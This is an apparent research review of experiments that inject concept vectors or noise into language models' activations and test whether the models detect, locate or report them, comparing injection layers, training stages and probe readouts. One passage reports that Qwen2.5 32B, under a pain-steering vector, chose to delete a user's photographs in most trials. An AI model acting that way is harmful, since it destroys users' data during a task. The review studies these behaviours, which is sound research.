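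A general weakening of the model's preferences would produce the same pattern, because it would affect the finished model, which strongly favors "no", more than the base model, which is already close to undecided. The comparison shows that later training is needed for reliable reports, but not that it taught the model to detect anything.

Base models have some usable information about injections. Rubin and colleagues asked the base version of OLMo 3 32B which of nine sentences had received a vector, and it answered correctly 89.6% of the time at the best setting.

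OLMo's developers publish snapshots from each stage of training, so Macar and colleagues could check when the difference between injected and control trials first appears. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, OLMo 3.1 32B claimed detection less often on injected trials than on controls. The next stage, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the model to favor the preferred answer in a pair over the rejected one. After DPO, the false positive rate was close to zero and detection was 9.8 percentage points higher.

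They trained the fine-tuned version themselves on 5,000 of OLMo's preference pairs to find out what mattered about DPO. The second column gives the detection rate minus the false positive rate, in percentage points.

| Further training | Difference |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 |
| Standard DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO without a reference model to stay close to | +12.8 |
| A different method that also contrasts the two answers | +14.3 |
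| Imitating only the preferred answers | −13.5 |
| DPO with the preferences shuffled at random | +0.6 |
| DPO with the preferences reversed | −21.8 |

The model had to learn from the contrast between better and worse answers, and seeing only good answers was not enough. The type of data mattered less. Leaving out any one type, such as code, math or safety, still gave a difference of at least 8.3 points, and training on any single type gave at least 3.8. But DPO probably doesn't fully explain Gemma's success. When Macar and colleagues applied it to Gemma's base version, the difference reached at most 4.6 points, compared with 38.2 for Google's finished model.

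The OLMo comparisons in the table use layer 25, and the published snapshots were also tested at layers 19 and 22. The experiments show that training affects detection, but all three layers lie between 30% and 39% of depth, which is too narrow a range to show whether training also changes the best layer.

Macar and colleagues also trained a single bias vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the output of one MLP in Gemma, and left the model's other weights unchanged. They used examples with 400 concepts to train Gemma to name the injected concept when there was one and to say there was none otherwise. On 100 new concepts, a bias vector at layer 29 raised the detection rate by 74.7 percentage points and the introspection rate by 54.7, with no false positives.

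The bias vector improved detection for concepts injected at many different layers, including layers after its own, but detection rates still varied across layers in much the same way. Training didn't even out the rates between layers 29 and 55, although its examples used injection layers from that whole range. Macar and colleagues conclude that the vector mainly strengthens a mechanism that Gemma already has and makes the model more willing to report what it detects. In Gemma, at least, reluctance to report lowers detection rates across layers but doesn't seem to determine where they peak.

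## Why is early injection best when the model must say where it happened?

Gemma 3 27B detects and names injected concepts best when researchers inject them at layer 37 of 62. When it only has to identify which sentence received the injection, it does best with injection at layer 18, less than a third of the way through. Some smaller models do best on this task with injection at the first layer.

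### Ten sentences and one number

Hahami and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B a localization task. The model reads ten short sentences, such as "The dog barks loudly", while the researchers add a concept vector to the tokens of one sentence. They write the model's answer up to "It is located in SENTENCE", so the model only has to supply a number.

A general shift towards "yes" can't help the model answer correctly here, because the researchers have already supplied the "yes" and the shift doesn't favor one number over another. They also inject the same vector into each of the ten sentences in turn, so a model that always answers "3" is right exactly one time in ten, the same as chance.

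Llama's accuracy reached 88% with injection at layer 2 of 32 and a strength of 5. It was 76% at layer 3 with the same strength and 65% at layer 4 with a strength of 8. From layer 11 on, accuracy was no better than chance. These are averages over ten concepts, and the best setting varied between concepts. For example, Llama located "origami" every time with injection at layer 0 and "recursion" every time with injection at layer 2.

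In a second task, Hahami and colleagues injected the same vector into two sentences at different strengths and asked which injection was stronger. They then swapped the strengths so that a preference for the first or second sentence would cancel out. Guessing gives 50%. At layer 3, Llama was right 83% of the time when the strengths were 3 and 7, and 73% when they were 2 and 6. At layers 15 to 30, it averaged 47%. They conclude that larger gaps in strength are easier to judge, but both of these pairs have a gap of 4, and accuracy still differed by ten points. Llama may not be comparing strengths, since it could do well by picking whichever sentence the injection disrupts more.

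In *Introspection via localization*, Godet (2025) tested injection at every layer of Gemma 3 27B, using five sentences, so chance was 20%. Accuracy peaked at layer 18, with 49 of 50 predictions correct (98%). A neighboring layer with 47 or 48 correct could easily be just as good, so the exact position of the peak is uncertain, but accuracy this far above chance is not luck.

### Picking whatever stands out

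Godet wrote that a model could not fake high accuracy on this task, but readers of the post were less sure. One asked Qwen 2.5 14B which sentence was the most abstract, without mentioning injected thoughts, and it chose the injected sentence at least as often as before. Godet's vectors came from pairs such as "dog" and "animal", so they may encode abstractness. Godet replied that a model might well perceive an injected thought as abstract. When Godet asked which sentence the model preferred, accuracy fell to chance, so the vector doesn't make the model choose the injected sentence whatever the question.

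Another reader put typos into one sentence and injected nothing into the activations. On every trial, Gemma 3 27B picked that sentence as the one with the injected thought. When one sentence had typos and another had the injected vector, it picked the one with typos 94% of the time.

High accuracy shows that the model's answer depends on where the injection was. But the model may be using whatever processing it normally uses to pick out odd text, such as typos. If so, early injection should work best, because typos enter at the bottom of the network and affect every layer, and a vector added at layer 0 or 2 does nearly the same.

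In a related control on three models, Zou and colleagues injected nothing and instead replaced one of the ten listed tokens with the word for a concept. The models located the replacement at most 11% of the time. This is weak evidence against the odd-text explanation, because a new word hardly stands out in a list of ten separate words, unlike a misspelled sentence among four correct ones.

### Noise instead of a concept

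Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, used random perturbations instead of concepts. They showed a model two sentences and applied either dropout or Gaussian noise to its activations on one of them. Dropout sets randomly chosen activations to zero and scales up the rest, while Gaussian noise adds a random number to each activation. They then asked the model which sentence they had perturbed, so chance accuracy was 50%.

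All eight models tested, with 8 to 36 billion parameters, located the disturbance with about 80% accuracy or better once it was strong enough, and most made no errors. As a control, the researchers disturbed one sentence and asked an easy question about content, such as which sentence was about animals. A model that always picked the disturbed sentence would get half of these questions right. Qwen3 32B got more than 95% right at strengths where it also located the disturbance perfectly.

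The models also weren't just picking the less probable text, since most gave the second sentence a higher probability with the disturbance than without it. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that the prompt had led the models to expect an altered sentence. They speculate that models track how far the activations stray from their usual range, rather than how probable the text is, but they did not test this.

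Their evidence on depth is coarse. In the main experiment, they disturbed every layer. When they disturbed only one third of the layers at a time, accuracy was slightly higher with the first third than with the whole network, so the extra noise in the later layers didn't help.

This small difference is useful because the experiment uses no concept vector. Hahami, Godet and Zou all made a new vector at each injection layer, so their early peaks could come from better vectors in early layers. But Gaussian noise of a fixed size may still favor early layers, where activations have smaller norms. Dropout is less open to this objection because the size of the disturbance depends on the activations it removes.

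### Is a late injection simply too weak?

Because activations grow with depth, the fixed strengths that Hahami and colleagues used make late injections relatively weaker. The results for Llama 3.1 8B fit this explanation in one respect, since the best settings they report use a strength of 5 at layers 2 and 3 but 8 at layer 4. The highest strength they tried for localization was 20, four times the best strength at layer 2. In any layer where activations are more than four times as large as at layer 2, even that strength is relatively weaker than the best layer 2 injection. With exponential growth, the later layers may well be past that point. Their sweep therefore can't show whether late injections fail because of their depth or their low relative strength.

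Two other studies scaled the injection to the activation norm, and the early advantage survived in both. Zou and colleagues tried every layer of three models at one to eight times the altered token's own norm, with 1,000 trials for each combination:

| Model | Number of layers | Best injection layer | Best strength, in multiples of the token's norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 36 | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 0 | 6 |
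| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 0 | 5 |

Hahami and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B. Scaling injections by the norm should have revealed any later peak that weak injections had hidden, but the best layer moved earlier, from 2 to 0. The tasks differ slightly, since Zou and colleagues altered single tokens rather than sentences.

Rubin and colleagues also found a steep drop in accuracy when the injected vector was scaled to the typical activation norm at each layer. At four times that norm, OLMo 3 32B located 89.6% of injections at layer 0 and 37.7% at layer 6 of 64, compared with 11% by chance. The drop therefore can't be explained by activations growing with depth, though the same relative strength may disrupt some layers more than others.

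Unequal injection strength probably exaggerates how completely Llama fails at later layers, but it doesn't create the early peak. It also doesn't explain why free reports peak later, because Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues scaled strength to the norm in Gemma 3 27B and its free reports were still best at layer 37.

### Larger models, and models trained on the task

Godet also compared models of up to 32 billion parameters, always injecting at a quarter of the network's depth with the same strength. The ability appeared at around one billion parameters and improved steadily with size. But a fixed strength makes the comparison unreliable, because an injection that suits a large model may overwhelm a small one.

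Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, avoided this problem by using the best layer and strength for each model. With five sentences, a one-billion-parameter Llama model still did no better than chance, while a three-billion-parameter model reached about 65% and Llama 3.1 8B reached about 88%. This is evidence that size has a real effect among small models.

Even in the 8B model, few combinations of layer and strength work. Hahami, Sinha and Jain tested the model with ten sentences, at every third layer and four strengths. Its accuracy averaged 16.8% across the 44 combinations, where chance is 10%. The average would be the same if the model were right 85% of the time in four combinations and guessed in the rest.

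They then trained the models on the localization task, choosing the injection layer at random for each example. The one-billion-parameter model's average accuracy rose from 9.6% to 60.6%. When they injected only at layer 3 during training, it rose to 28.2%.

The trained model has 16 layers, so testing every third layer presumably means layers 0, 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15. Perfect accuracy at the first three and guessing at the others would average only 55%. To average 60.6%, the model must have located some injections at layer 9 or later, past the middle of the network. The researchers used unit vectors with strengths of at most 10, so even fairly weak late injections must leave a trace that a model can learn to use. Untrained models therefore don't fail at these depths because of a fixed limit of the architecture.

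Hahami, Sinha and Jain also report that the training carried over to the strength-comparison task, which the model had not been trained on. Its average score on that task rose from 30.2% to at most 52.2%. Chance is 50%, so this is weak evidence that the model learned to judge strength.

### Why free reports from the same model peak later

The tasks differ in where researchers inject, what the model has to work out, and how it answers:

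| Task | Model | Tokens that receive the injection | Required answer | Best injection depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice and name a concept | Gemma 3 27B | the end of the prompt and the whole answer | free text | layer 37 of 62 (60%) |
| Locate a concept vector | Gemma 3 27B | one of five sentences | a number | layer 18 of 62 (29%) |
| Locate a concept vector | Llama 3.1 8B | one of ten sentences | a number | layer 2 of 32 (6%) |
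| Locate a concept vector or answer "none" | Llama 3.1 8B | one of ten tokens | a label or "none" | layer 0 of 32 |
| Locate dropout or noise | eight models | one of two sentences | a letter | first third slightly better than all layers |
| Name a concept and, separately, copy the text | Claude Opus 4.1 | one sentence | a word, then the sentence | about two thirds |

**Attention has to carry the signal** in a localization task. The researchers inject the concept into only one sentence, but the answer comes from the last position in the prompt, so attention heads above the injection layer must move the information there. Moving the injection up one layer leaves one fewer layer of heads to do this, and an injection at the output of the last layer leaves none. In the standard free-report experiment, injection continues through the answer, so a vector added at layer 37 can affect the answer directly.

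The picture experiment by Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues supports this explanation, because vectors added only to the picture's tokens also worked at layers before 37. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Opus 4.1 still did best with injection about two thirds of the way through the model when Lindsey confined the vector to a single sentence. However, Claude had to name the concept, which a localization task doesn't require.

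The model doesn't have to name the concept, so a vector that carries little meaning may be good enough. The vectors that Zou and colleagues recorded at layer 0 probably hold little information about the concept, but scaling such a vector to several times the activation norm makes it a large disturbance. That could mark a position clearly even if the model couldn't say what the vector means.

The direction of the vector still matters. When Zou and colleagues replaced the concept vectors with random ones of the same length, accuracy fell from 48–84% to 0–7%. The models usually answered "none", about as often as without an injection. Zou and colleagues conclude that a general anomaly detector can't explain the results.

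That conclusion is too strong, because the comparison favors concepts. Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best, out of a large vocabulary, but did not select the random vectors. They also chose the layer and strength to suit concepts. Rubin and colleagues did not select concepts this way, and they found a much smaller gap at layer 6 of OLMo 3 32B, which located 42.8% of concept vectors and 32.6% of random ones. The models that Fornasiere and colleagues tested located pure noise. A meaningful direction seems to help, but models can often locate an injection without one.

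**The answer format is fixed**, and in most of these experiments the model doesn't have to decide whether anything happened. Godet suggests that this explains the difference from Lindsey's results, because a free report also requires the model to be willing to say it noticed something. OLMo 3.1 32B fits this account. Fornasiere and colleagues found that it located disturbances very well but rarely said "yes" when they showed it a single sentence and asked whether they had perturbed that sentence. Preference training had made it answer "no" more often to any question without a clear answer, including whether a coin had landed on heads.

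Reluctance can explain why scores are lower in free reports, but it explains the later peak poorly. The bias vector that Macar and colleagues trained made Gemma 3 27B more likely to report injections but hardly changed how detection varied with depth. The models that Zou and colleagues tested could answer "none", and injection at early layers still worked best. With the labels 0 to 9 in order, Gemma 3 12B located 84% of injections and correctly answered "none" on 93% of trials without one. Llama 3.1 8B was less reliable, answering "none" on only 13% of trials without an injection when the researchers shuffled the labels.

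The scoring rule may matter more than willingness. Suppose ten numbers start with equal logits and an injection raises the correct one by 1. The correct number then has a probability of only e ÷ (e + 9), or about 23%, but the researchers count the answer as correct because that number has the highest logit. A change of the same size would rarely turn a firm "no" into a "yes". Localization can therefore detect early injections whose effect is too weak to show in a free report. The model also doesn't have to write a coherent sentence, so strong early injections that would garble a free report can still count as successes.

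The two Gemma 3 27B experiments differ in all of these ways, and in how the researchers made their vectors, so we can't attribute the gap between layers 18 and 37 to any one difference. Lindsey's single-sentence task suggests that having to name the concept explains an important part of the gap, but that result comes from a different model. A direct test would inject the same vectors into the same sentence of Gemma's prompt, and ask for the sentence's number in one run and the concept's name in another.

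## Can an injection be visible inside a model that does not report it?

Researchers can often read an injection from a model's activations even when the model denies it or points to the wrong sentence. A low score in a layer sweep therefore doesn't show that the injection left no trace. It is harder to tell whether the model could have used such a trace.

### The layer where researchers inject and the layer where they read

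The layer where researchers inject a concept is easy to confuse with the layer where they read the activations. In Gemma 3 27B, the best place to add a concept vector is layer 37 of 62 (60% of depth). In Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, a programming model from Alibaba, researchers added vectors at layers 21 to 42 of 64 and found the clearest signs of an injection when they read the activations at about layer 60 (94% of depth). The two percentages don't conflict, because only the first is an injection depth.

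The layer where a concept is injected and the layers where its effect becomes readable can be far apart within one experiment. Hahami and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B is best at identifying which sentence received an injection when the injection is made at layer 2. When they injected there and applied the logit lens to the later layers, the correct sentence number emerged gradually between layers 4 and 20.

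### Removing the concept before asking about it

The Qwen result comes from *Latent Introspection*, in which Pearson-Vogel and colleagues ran a two-turn conversation with the model. In the first turn, they added a concept vector at every layer from 21 to 42 while the model processed an explanation of the experiment and a fixed reply of two brackets. They then removed the vector and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought in its previous message. They started its answer with "The answer is" and measured the probability that the next word would be "yes".

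The text is identical with and without the injection, and the vector is no longer being added when the model reads the question. Only the activations that the model cached for its attention heads during the first turn differ, so any change in the answer must come from them.

With no further information in the prompt, injection raised the average probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%, so sampled answers would almost always be "no". When the first message also included a document that explained how cached activations carry information between tokens and contained the abstract of Lindsey's paper, the probability of "yes" was 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without one.

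These are averages over nine concepts. In a post about the paper, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues say they picked the nine partly because the model detected them well, so the rate for an arbitrary concept is probably lower.

*Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, by Pearson-Vogel (writing as vgel), describes an earlier experiment that allows a rough check on whether this is only a general shift towards "yes". With the same document in the prompt, injecting "cat" raised "yes" from 0.757% to 53.1% on the detection question, and from 0.001% to 0.005% on factual questions whose answer is "no". These are shifts of about 5.0 and 1.6 in the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits. The second figure is imprecise because the post rounds to the nearest 0.001%, but it can hardly be above 2.4. A shift common to all questions would then explain at most about half of the effect. Compression of the logit difference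 towards zero fits even less well, because the factual questions started much further below zero and should have moved more.

A control in the later paper gave a less favourable result. Answers to questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, also shifted towards "yes", by up to 25.8 points. With several of the prompts, they shifted more than answers to the detection question did. With the informative document, answers to the detection question shifted more, by 39.1 points. Random noise of the same length as the concept vectors had almost no effect, with an average shift of 0.24 points over 16 prompts, compared with 21.1 for concepts.

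### A "yes" that fades in the last layers

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also applied the logit lens at the position where the model answers. No sign of a "yes" appeared in layers 21 to 42, where they had added the vector to the earlier tokens. It emerged around layer 48, and the gap between injected and uninjected trials was widest at layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" approached 100% under the most effective prompts. It then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. The pattern across layers was similar with every prompt. Lederman and Mahowald saw a comparable late drop in Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B.

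Why the "yes" fades is unknown. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest three explanations but test none of them: training after pretraining may have taught the model to deny unusual abilities, the model may fall back on "no" when a question is unfamiliar, or the habit of answering "no" may come from the pretraining text.

In the earlier post, vgel found two separate rises in "yes". One, at layers 46 to 52, appeared only with a strong injection and the long prompt. The other, from layer 52 to about layer 61, also appeared to a lesser extent without an injection. vgel warns that the logit lens can mislead, and one possible reason is the way both experiments count "yes". They add up several spellings and include the Chinese word 是, which also means "is". After the words "The answer is", a middle layer might favor 是 without favoring an affirmative answer. This could help explain the rise without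 an injection, but not why the rise is larger with one.

### Which of nine concepts was it?

When the researchers asked the model to name the concept freely, it gave generic answers, so they showed it a numbered list of the nine concepts instead. They shuffled the order between trials and read the probabilities of the numbers with the logit lens. The correct number changes with the order of the list, so a lingering tendency to write "love" doesn't help the model choose it.

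They scored the result as mutual information, which measures how far the readout narrows down the injected concept. A readout that always gives the same concept scores 0 bits, and a perfect one scores log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. The score was 0.61 bits without the informative document and 1.05 bits with it. The best of 24 prompts reached 1.66 bits. Results with the informative document varied widely between concepts:

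| Injected concept | Chosen when injected | Chosen on average over all nine injections |
|---|---|---|
| programming | 99.7% | 43.0% |
| truth | 95.6% | 32.1% |
| love | 38.9% | 4.8% |
| music | 11.8% | 6.3% |
| fear | 10.2% | 1.6% |
| death | 5.9% | 10.7% |
| creativity | 4.2% | 1.2% |
| cats | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| bread | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The middle column averages 29.7%, compared with 11.1% by chance. "Programming" and "truth" make up 75% of all choices, and a programming model may favor "programming" whatever the researchers inject. "Love" is better evidence, since the readout chose it eight times as often when it was injected as it did on average. All these figures come from layer 62 and exclude the "no injection" option, so they describe what researchers could read rather than what the model would have answered.

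The cat vector in the earlier post was easy to detect, at 53.1%, but in this test the readout almost never selected cats from the list. The comparison is loose because the two experiments used slightly different vectors, but it is consistent with Lederman and Mahowald's view that a model can detect an injection without identifying the concept.

Lederman and Mahowald also object that the list shows only that the effects of an injection persist. The cached activations may resemble the word "love" closely enough for attention to favor that item, much as an earlier paragraph about love might. The model would then pick the right number without any process that recognizes an injected thought. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept the point and claim only that the answers depend on which concept they injected.

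### The prompt doesn't have to be true

Other results make it doubtful that the informative document's explanation helps the model to introspect. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tried four descriptions of the intervention with six choices of background text. They scored each combination by averaging the rate of "yes" on injected trials and the rate of "no" on the others, so guessing gives 50%. With the informative document, Qwen scored 70% when the description was correct and 84% when it wrongly said that the researchers had retrained the model's weights. Qwen also scored 84% with meaningless Latin filler as the background text, when the question was simply whether some concept seemed particularly salient.

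In Llama 3.3 70B, the document lowered the score from 75.2% to 37.9%, mainly because it led the model to answer "yes" on 97% of trials without an injection. The rise to 39.9% in Qwen is therefore good evidence that a plain question can miss a signal, but much weaker evidence that the model understood how to look for one.

The choice of injection layers also mattered. vgel tried every continuous range of layers for "cat" and settled on layers 18 to 33, or 28% to 52% of depth. With the informative document, the probability of "yes" rose from 53.1% to 89.5% for "cat", and from 20.2% to 73.0% for "bread", which vgel had not used to choose the range. But when vgel asked the model what it was thinking about, injection in this range no longer made it talk about cats or bread. The layers where an injection was easiest to detect differed from those where it most changed what the model wrote. vgel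 passed over ranges that seemed too early, so this range isn't an estimate of the best depth.

### A classifier and a model on the same trials

Rubin and colleagues compared how well OLMo 3 32B and a linear probe could locate an injection. They asked the model which of nine sentences they had altered, and on the same trials they trained the probe to identify that sentence from the model's layer 24 activations at the position just before its answer.

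| Injection layer | Probe at layer 24 | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% | 89.6% |
| 6 | 83.1% | 37.7% |

With injection at layer 6, the probe succeeded more than twice as often as the model. A probe trained on shuffled labels scored only 12.0%, so the procedure alone doesn't explain the probe's high accuracy. Moving the injection down six layers fixed most of the model's errors, so someone who had tested only layer 6 might have wrongly concluded that the model was poor at this task.

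However, the probe learned from 288 labelled trials, while the model had no examples. This difference in training could explain part of the gap between them.

OLMo's developers publish checkpoints from pretraining, so Rubin and colleagues could track both measures during training, with injection at layer 0. After 8.4 billion tokens, the probe was right on 98.3% of trials and the model on 11.1%, exactly chance. That checkpoint had seen about 0.2% of the text that a later one had processed and may be unable to answer any question of this kind, so its failure is weak evidence about introspection in particular. The finished base model usually answers correctly, so the ability to answer developed long after the probe could easily read the information.

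Even before training, the probe was right on 37.2% of trials. Rubin and colleagues then removed the instructions and the question, and injected random vectors at layer 6 of three networks with random weights. When the vectors had eight times the typical activation norm, a probe identified the altered sentence on 31.5% of trials just after the list and on 21.5% after 256 more tokens. Without an injection, it was right on 11.5% and 10.9% of trials, respectively.

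A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it can't be aware of an injection in any useful sense. But attention mixes information from earlier tokens into later ones whatever its weights are, and that is enough to leave a trace that a probe can read. The probes also depended on the format of the text, since those trained on numbered lists fell to about chance when the sentence numbers were removed.

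### Eight models whose reports carry almost nothing

In smaller models, a change can be visible internally yet go almost entirely unreported. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) tested eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. Each model worked on questions from ordinary benchmarks while Ferrara altered one part of its computation, for example by zeroing or rescaling activations. Ferrara then asked whether anything had changed. The models had no concept to name, because these interventions do not inject one.

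Three comparisons guard against false successes. In sham runs, Ferrara asked the same question but altered nothing. Other runs used random disturbances meant to change the output as much as the main intervention did, but the match was close in only one model. In the third comparison, an unaltered copy of the model answered from the visible text alone.

The main score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen altered trial gets a higher detection score than a randomly chosen sham trial, with ties counted as half. In the two models that Ferrara tested most, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, it was 0.5007 over 11,216 pairs of trials, where chance is 0.5. Qwen almost always said that nothing had changed, and Mistral almost always said that something had. In three models, Ferrara also varied the layer of the intervention between layers 8 and 31, and reports stayed at chance throughout. This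 layer sweep is a poor comparison with the peaks in Claude and Gemma, because those experiments injected meaningful concepts into larger models.

A linear probe could distinguish altered from unaltered runs. At layer 16, where Ferrara intervened, its accuracy was 95.8% in Qwen and 75.0% in Mistral. At layers 20 and 24, it made no errors on 48 test items in either model, though the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%. Ferrara also trained a copy of Qwen to report the intervention, and the copy answered correctly on all 100 altered and all 100 sham trials with new directions.

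The original Qwen did respond differently on altered trials when Ferrara asked how confident it was that nothing had changed. Its confidence averaged 0.86 on sham trials and 0.62 on altered ones. Using confidence as the detection score gives an AUROC of 0.647. The lower confidence could be a faint sign that the model noticed the change, but a disturbance might also make it less certain of any answer.

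### A vector that changes behavior and goes unreported

A follow-up, *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026), used a meaningful vector, which separates sentences about pain from similar sentences about sadness, fear and other states. Ferrara added it after layer 38 of Qwen2.5 32B while the model carried out a neutral task, then asked in a new turn what had changed. Half of the trials used a version of the model that other researchers had trained to stop denying feelings.

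Neither version named pain in any of 2,880 trials. A probe at layer 61, reading the activations just before the report, distinguished pain from sadness with at least 99.6% accuracy. When the model had only the text of its altered answer, the probe's accuracy was 62% to 69%.

"Pain" may not accurately describe what the vector represents. When Ferrara tried it on Llama 3.1 8B with ten prompts at each strength, the model produced words such as "guilty" and "worthless" but none for physical pain. But a wrong label can't explain why Qwen2.5 32B, without the extra training, answered that nothing at all had changed in all 17,640 reports.

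The vector affected later processing, although the model did not use the injected information to answer questions about it. When Ferrara offered the same model a choice between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials with the pain vector and in 16% to 29% with the sadness vector.

In the smaller models, some other vectors slightly raised the probability of their own names. Ferrara found this for joy, calm, oceans, bread and music, mostly in Qwen2.5 7B, by reading the probabilities of all the possible answers. Counting written answers would have missed this effect, as in Pearson-Vogel's experiment.

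### Why a successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses the information

Ferrara concludes that the failure lies on the path from the internal state to the report. That conclusion fits the finding that a probe can detect injections the model does not report, but the same finding would also appear if no such path existed.

Suppose an activation had only two entries, *a* and *b*, and an injection changed *b* while the later layers computed the answer from *a* alone. A probe that reads *b* would detect every injection, yet erasing *b* would leave the model's answer unchanged. Real activations have thousands of entries and can hold a lot of information that later layers don't use, such as information left over from earlier processing (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, treats this disconnect between the probe and the original model as a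 main limitation of the method.

Training a model to report the injection doesn't settle the question either. If the training succeeds, it shows that the model has enough information to answer correctly, but the training may have created the missing path from that information to the report.

A causal test changes the information and checks whether the report changes with it. Belinkov describes studies in which removing a property that a probe could read easily sometimes barely hurt the model's performance. Macar and colleagues ran a causal test on Gemma 3 27B. They reset the features that support a default "no", and detection fell sharply. This links a particular internal signal to the report, which probe accuracy alone can't do.

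Ferrara added the pain vector directly at the token where Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B give their reports. Across seven injection layers and two strengths, Llama named pain on at most 5 of 60 trials and Qwen on at most 1. During the task, a probe could still identify the added vector, even at the last layer, with 99.5% accuracy in Llama and 84% in Qwen. In these two models, having the information at the reporting token, even in the final layer, was not enough to produce a report.

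## Does the band reflect remaining computation or the place where reports are read out?

The evidence mostly favors the place where reports are read out, although a model also seems to need a few layers of computation before it. In Gemma 3 27B, the same component at layer 45 mattered most whether researchers injected the concept at layer 29 or 37. In looped models, which run the same layers several times, injections were harder to report when more computation remained. Neither result explains why free reports also fail after early injection, but poor concept vectors from the early layers are a likely cause.

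### What each reading predicts

On the processing-depth reading, success depends on how many layers are left to process the injected vector. The model has to detect the anomaly and turn this into an answer, and each step takes layers. Late injections fail because too few layers remain. Early injections leave the most layers, so the model should report them at least as well as injections in the middle.

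On the readout-depth explanation, particular components at particular layers produce the report. To be reported, an injected concept must enter before these components and reach them in a form they respond to. An injection after them comes too late, even if many layers remain.

Both readings predict failure close to the output, so the falling side of the curve fits either. The rising side is harder to explain by processing depth. When Gemma 3 27B was shown a plain gray picture, its success rate was zero with injection at layer 21, which leaves 40 layers, and 38% at layer 37, which leaves 24. The processing-depth reading can explain this only with an extra assumption, for example that the vector fades as it passes through later layers or that early-layer vectors are poor. The readout-depth reading allows for both, because it already requires a usable signal where the report is read out. Localization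 results seem to fit processing depth better, since several models do best with injection in the first few layers.

### Why one sweep cannot separate them

In a model with *N* layers numbered from 0, an injection at the output of layer *L* leaves

remaining layers = *N* − 1 − *L*

If the reader is at layer *R*, the injection is

distance to the reader = *R* − *L*

layers below it. The difference between the two is *N* − 1 − *R*, which doesn't depend on *L*. In Gemma 3 27B, with a reader at layer 45, it is always 16. A curve plotted against one quantity becomes a curve against the other if you slide the axis by 16. Suppose that success collapsed for every injection after layer 44. That would fit a reader at layer 45, but it would fit equally well if a report needed at least 17 more layers of any kind.

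Comparing models of different depths could help distinguish these explanations. If a report needs a fixed number of remaining layers, the best injection layer should always be the same distance from the end. Gemma's best layer leaves 24 layers. Naming in Qwen3 235B was best at the label L70, which leaves 23 layers if the label is a layer number and about 27 if it is a percentage. This close agreement could easily be a coincidence, because the Qwen grid had steps of five. Llama 3.1 405B doesn't fit the pattern, because its best injection point leaves roughly 90 layers.

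Comparing tasks within one model is more useful, because the number of remaining layers at a given injection layer is then the same for every task. Claude Opus 4.1 could name a concept injected two thirds of the way through its layers, but injection there didn't make it accept a prefilled word. Injection for the prefill task worked best at an earlier layer. Remaining computation could still explain this difference if the prefill task needs more of it.

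That reply works less well for Gemma's reports about pictures. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues added an object's vector to the image tokens at layer 29, Gemma didn't report seeing the object, although 32 layers remained. The text positions read the image before about layer 25, so the remaining layers couldn't help. In at least one task, then, the limit comes from where the model reads the information, though that task concerns what Gemma sees and not what it reports as a thought.

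### The vector changes along with the layer

A third possibility is that the peak partly shows where the model represents concepts best. Lindsey raises this possibility because he extracted each vector at the layer where he injected it, so his sweep did not vary the extraction and injection layers separately.

Concept vectors from early layers are probably poor. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens found words for abstract concepts only from about 38% of depth, and a small part of each concept vector accounted for most of its effect on naming. To test whether the rest of the vector could affect naming by another route, Gurnee and colleagues injected only that remainder while holding the model's activity along the relevant word directions at its normal values in every layer and at every position. This control reduced the remainder's already small effect on naming to almost nothing.

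So Claude apparently has to represent a concept along these word directions at some point to name it. A concept injected early could still be reported if later layers converted its vector into this form. But the remainder had little effect even when the researchers left the later layers free to convert it, so this conversion may be weak. The experiment is only indirect evidence about vectors from the first third of the network, because its vectors came from the layers where the lens works.

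Vector quality can't fully explain the band, because Lindsey's tasks used the same vectors and still peaked at different layers. But it could explain much of the rise before the peak in free reports.

### Following one injection through Llama 3.1 8B

Hahami and colleagues make the most detailed argument for processing depth, based on tracing an injection through Llama 3.1 8B. They added a concept vector to one of five sentences at layer 2 and asked the model which sentence contained it. The injection strength was 6, which makes the vector about 2.4 times as long as a typical activation at that layer.

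They first measured how the injection changed the final token's attention to each sentence, for each of the model's 1,024 attention heads, and checked whether the largest increase fell on the right sentence. Chance is 20%. At layer 3, all 32 heads were correct on every trial. Accuracy was 67% to 97% in layers 4 to 8 and averaged 37% from layer 20 on. Heads in layers 0 to 2 scored 13%, and since the injection can't have affected them, the gap between 13% and 20% roughly indicates how noisy the measure is.

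The perfect score at layer 3 shows that the signal is available, but not that the model has recognized anything. The vector is so long that it changes what every head in the next layer receives from that sentence, so some shift in attention is almost inevitable.

The answer took more layers to form. When Hahami and colleagues applied the logit lens at the final token, it gave the right sentence on 28% of trials at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20. They conclude that the model needs 10 to 15 layers to turn the signal into an answer, and that an injection at layer 20 leaves too few.

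Hahami and colleagues' own sweep doesn't fit well with the idea that any 10 to 15 layers after the injection are enough. Accuracy was no better than chance for injections at layer 11 or later. Yet an injection at layer 11 leaves 20 layers, more than the 18 that the layer 2 injection took to reach its plateau. Even an injection at layer 20 leaves 11, and the layer 2 injection had reached 60% after only ten. It seems more likely that particular layers are needed, and Hahami and colleagues come close to this view when they place the critical window in layers 3 to 8. Two differences weaken the comparison: the sweep used ten sentences where the tracing used five, and its fixed strengths made later injections relatively weaker.

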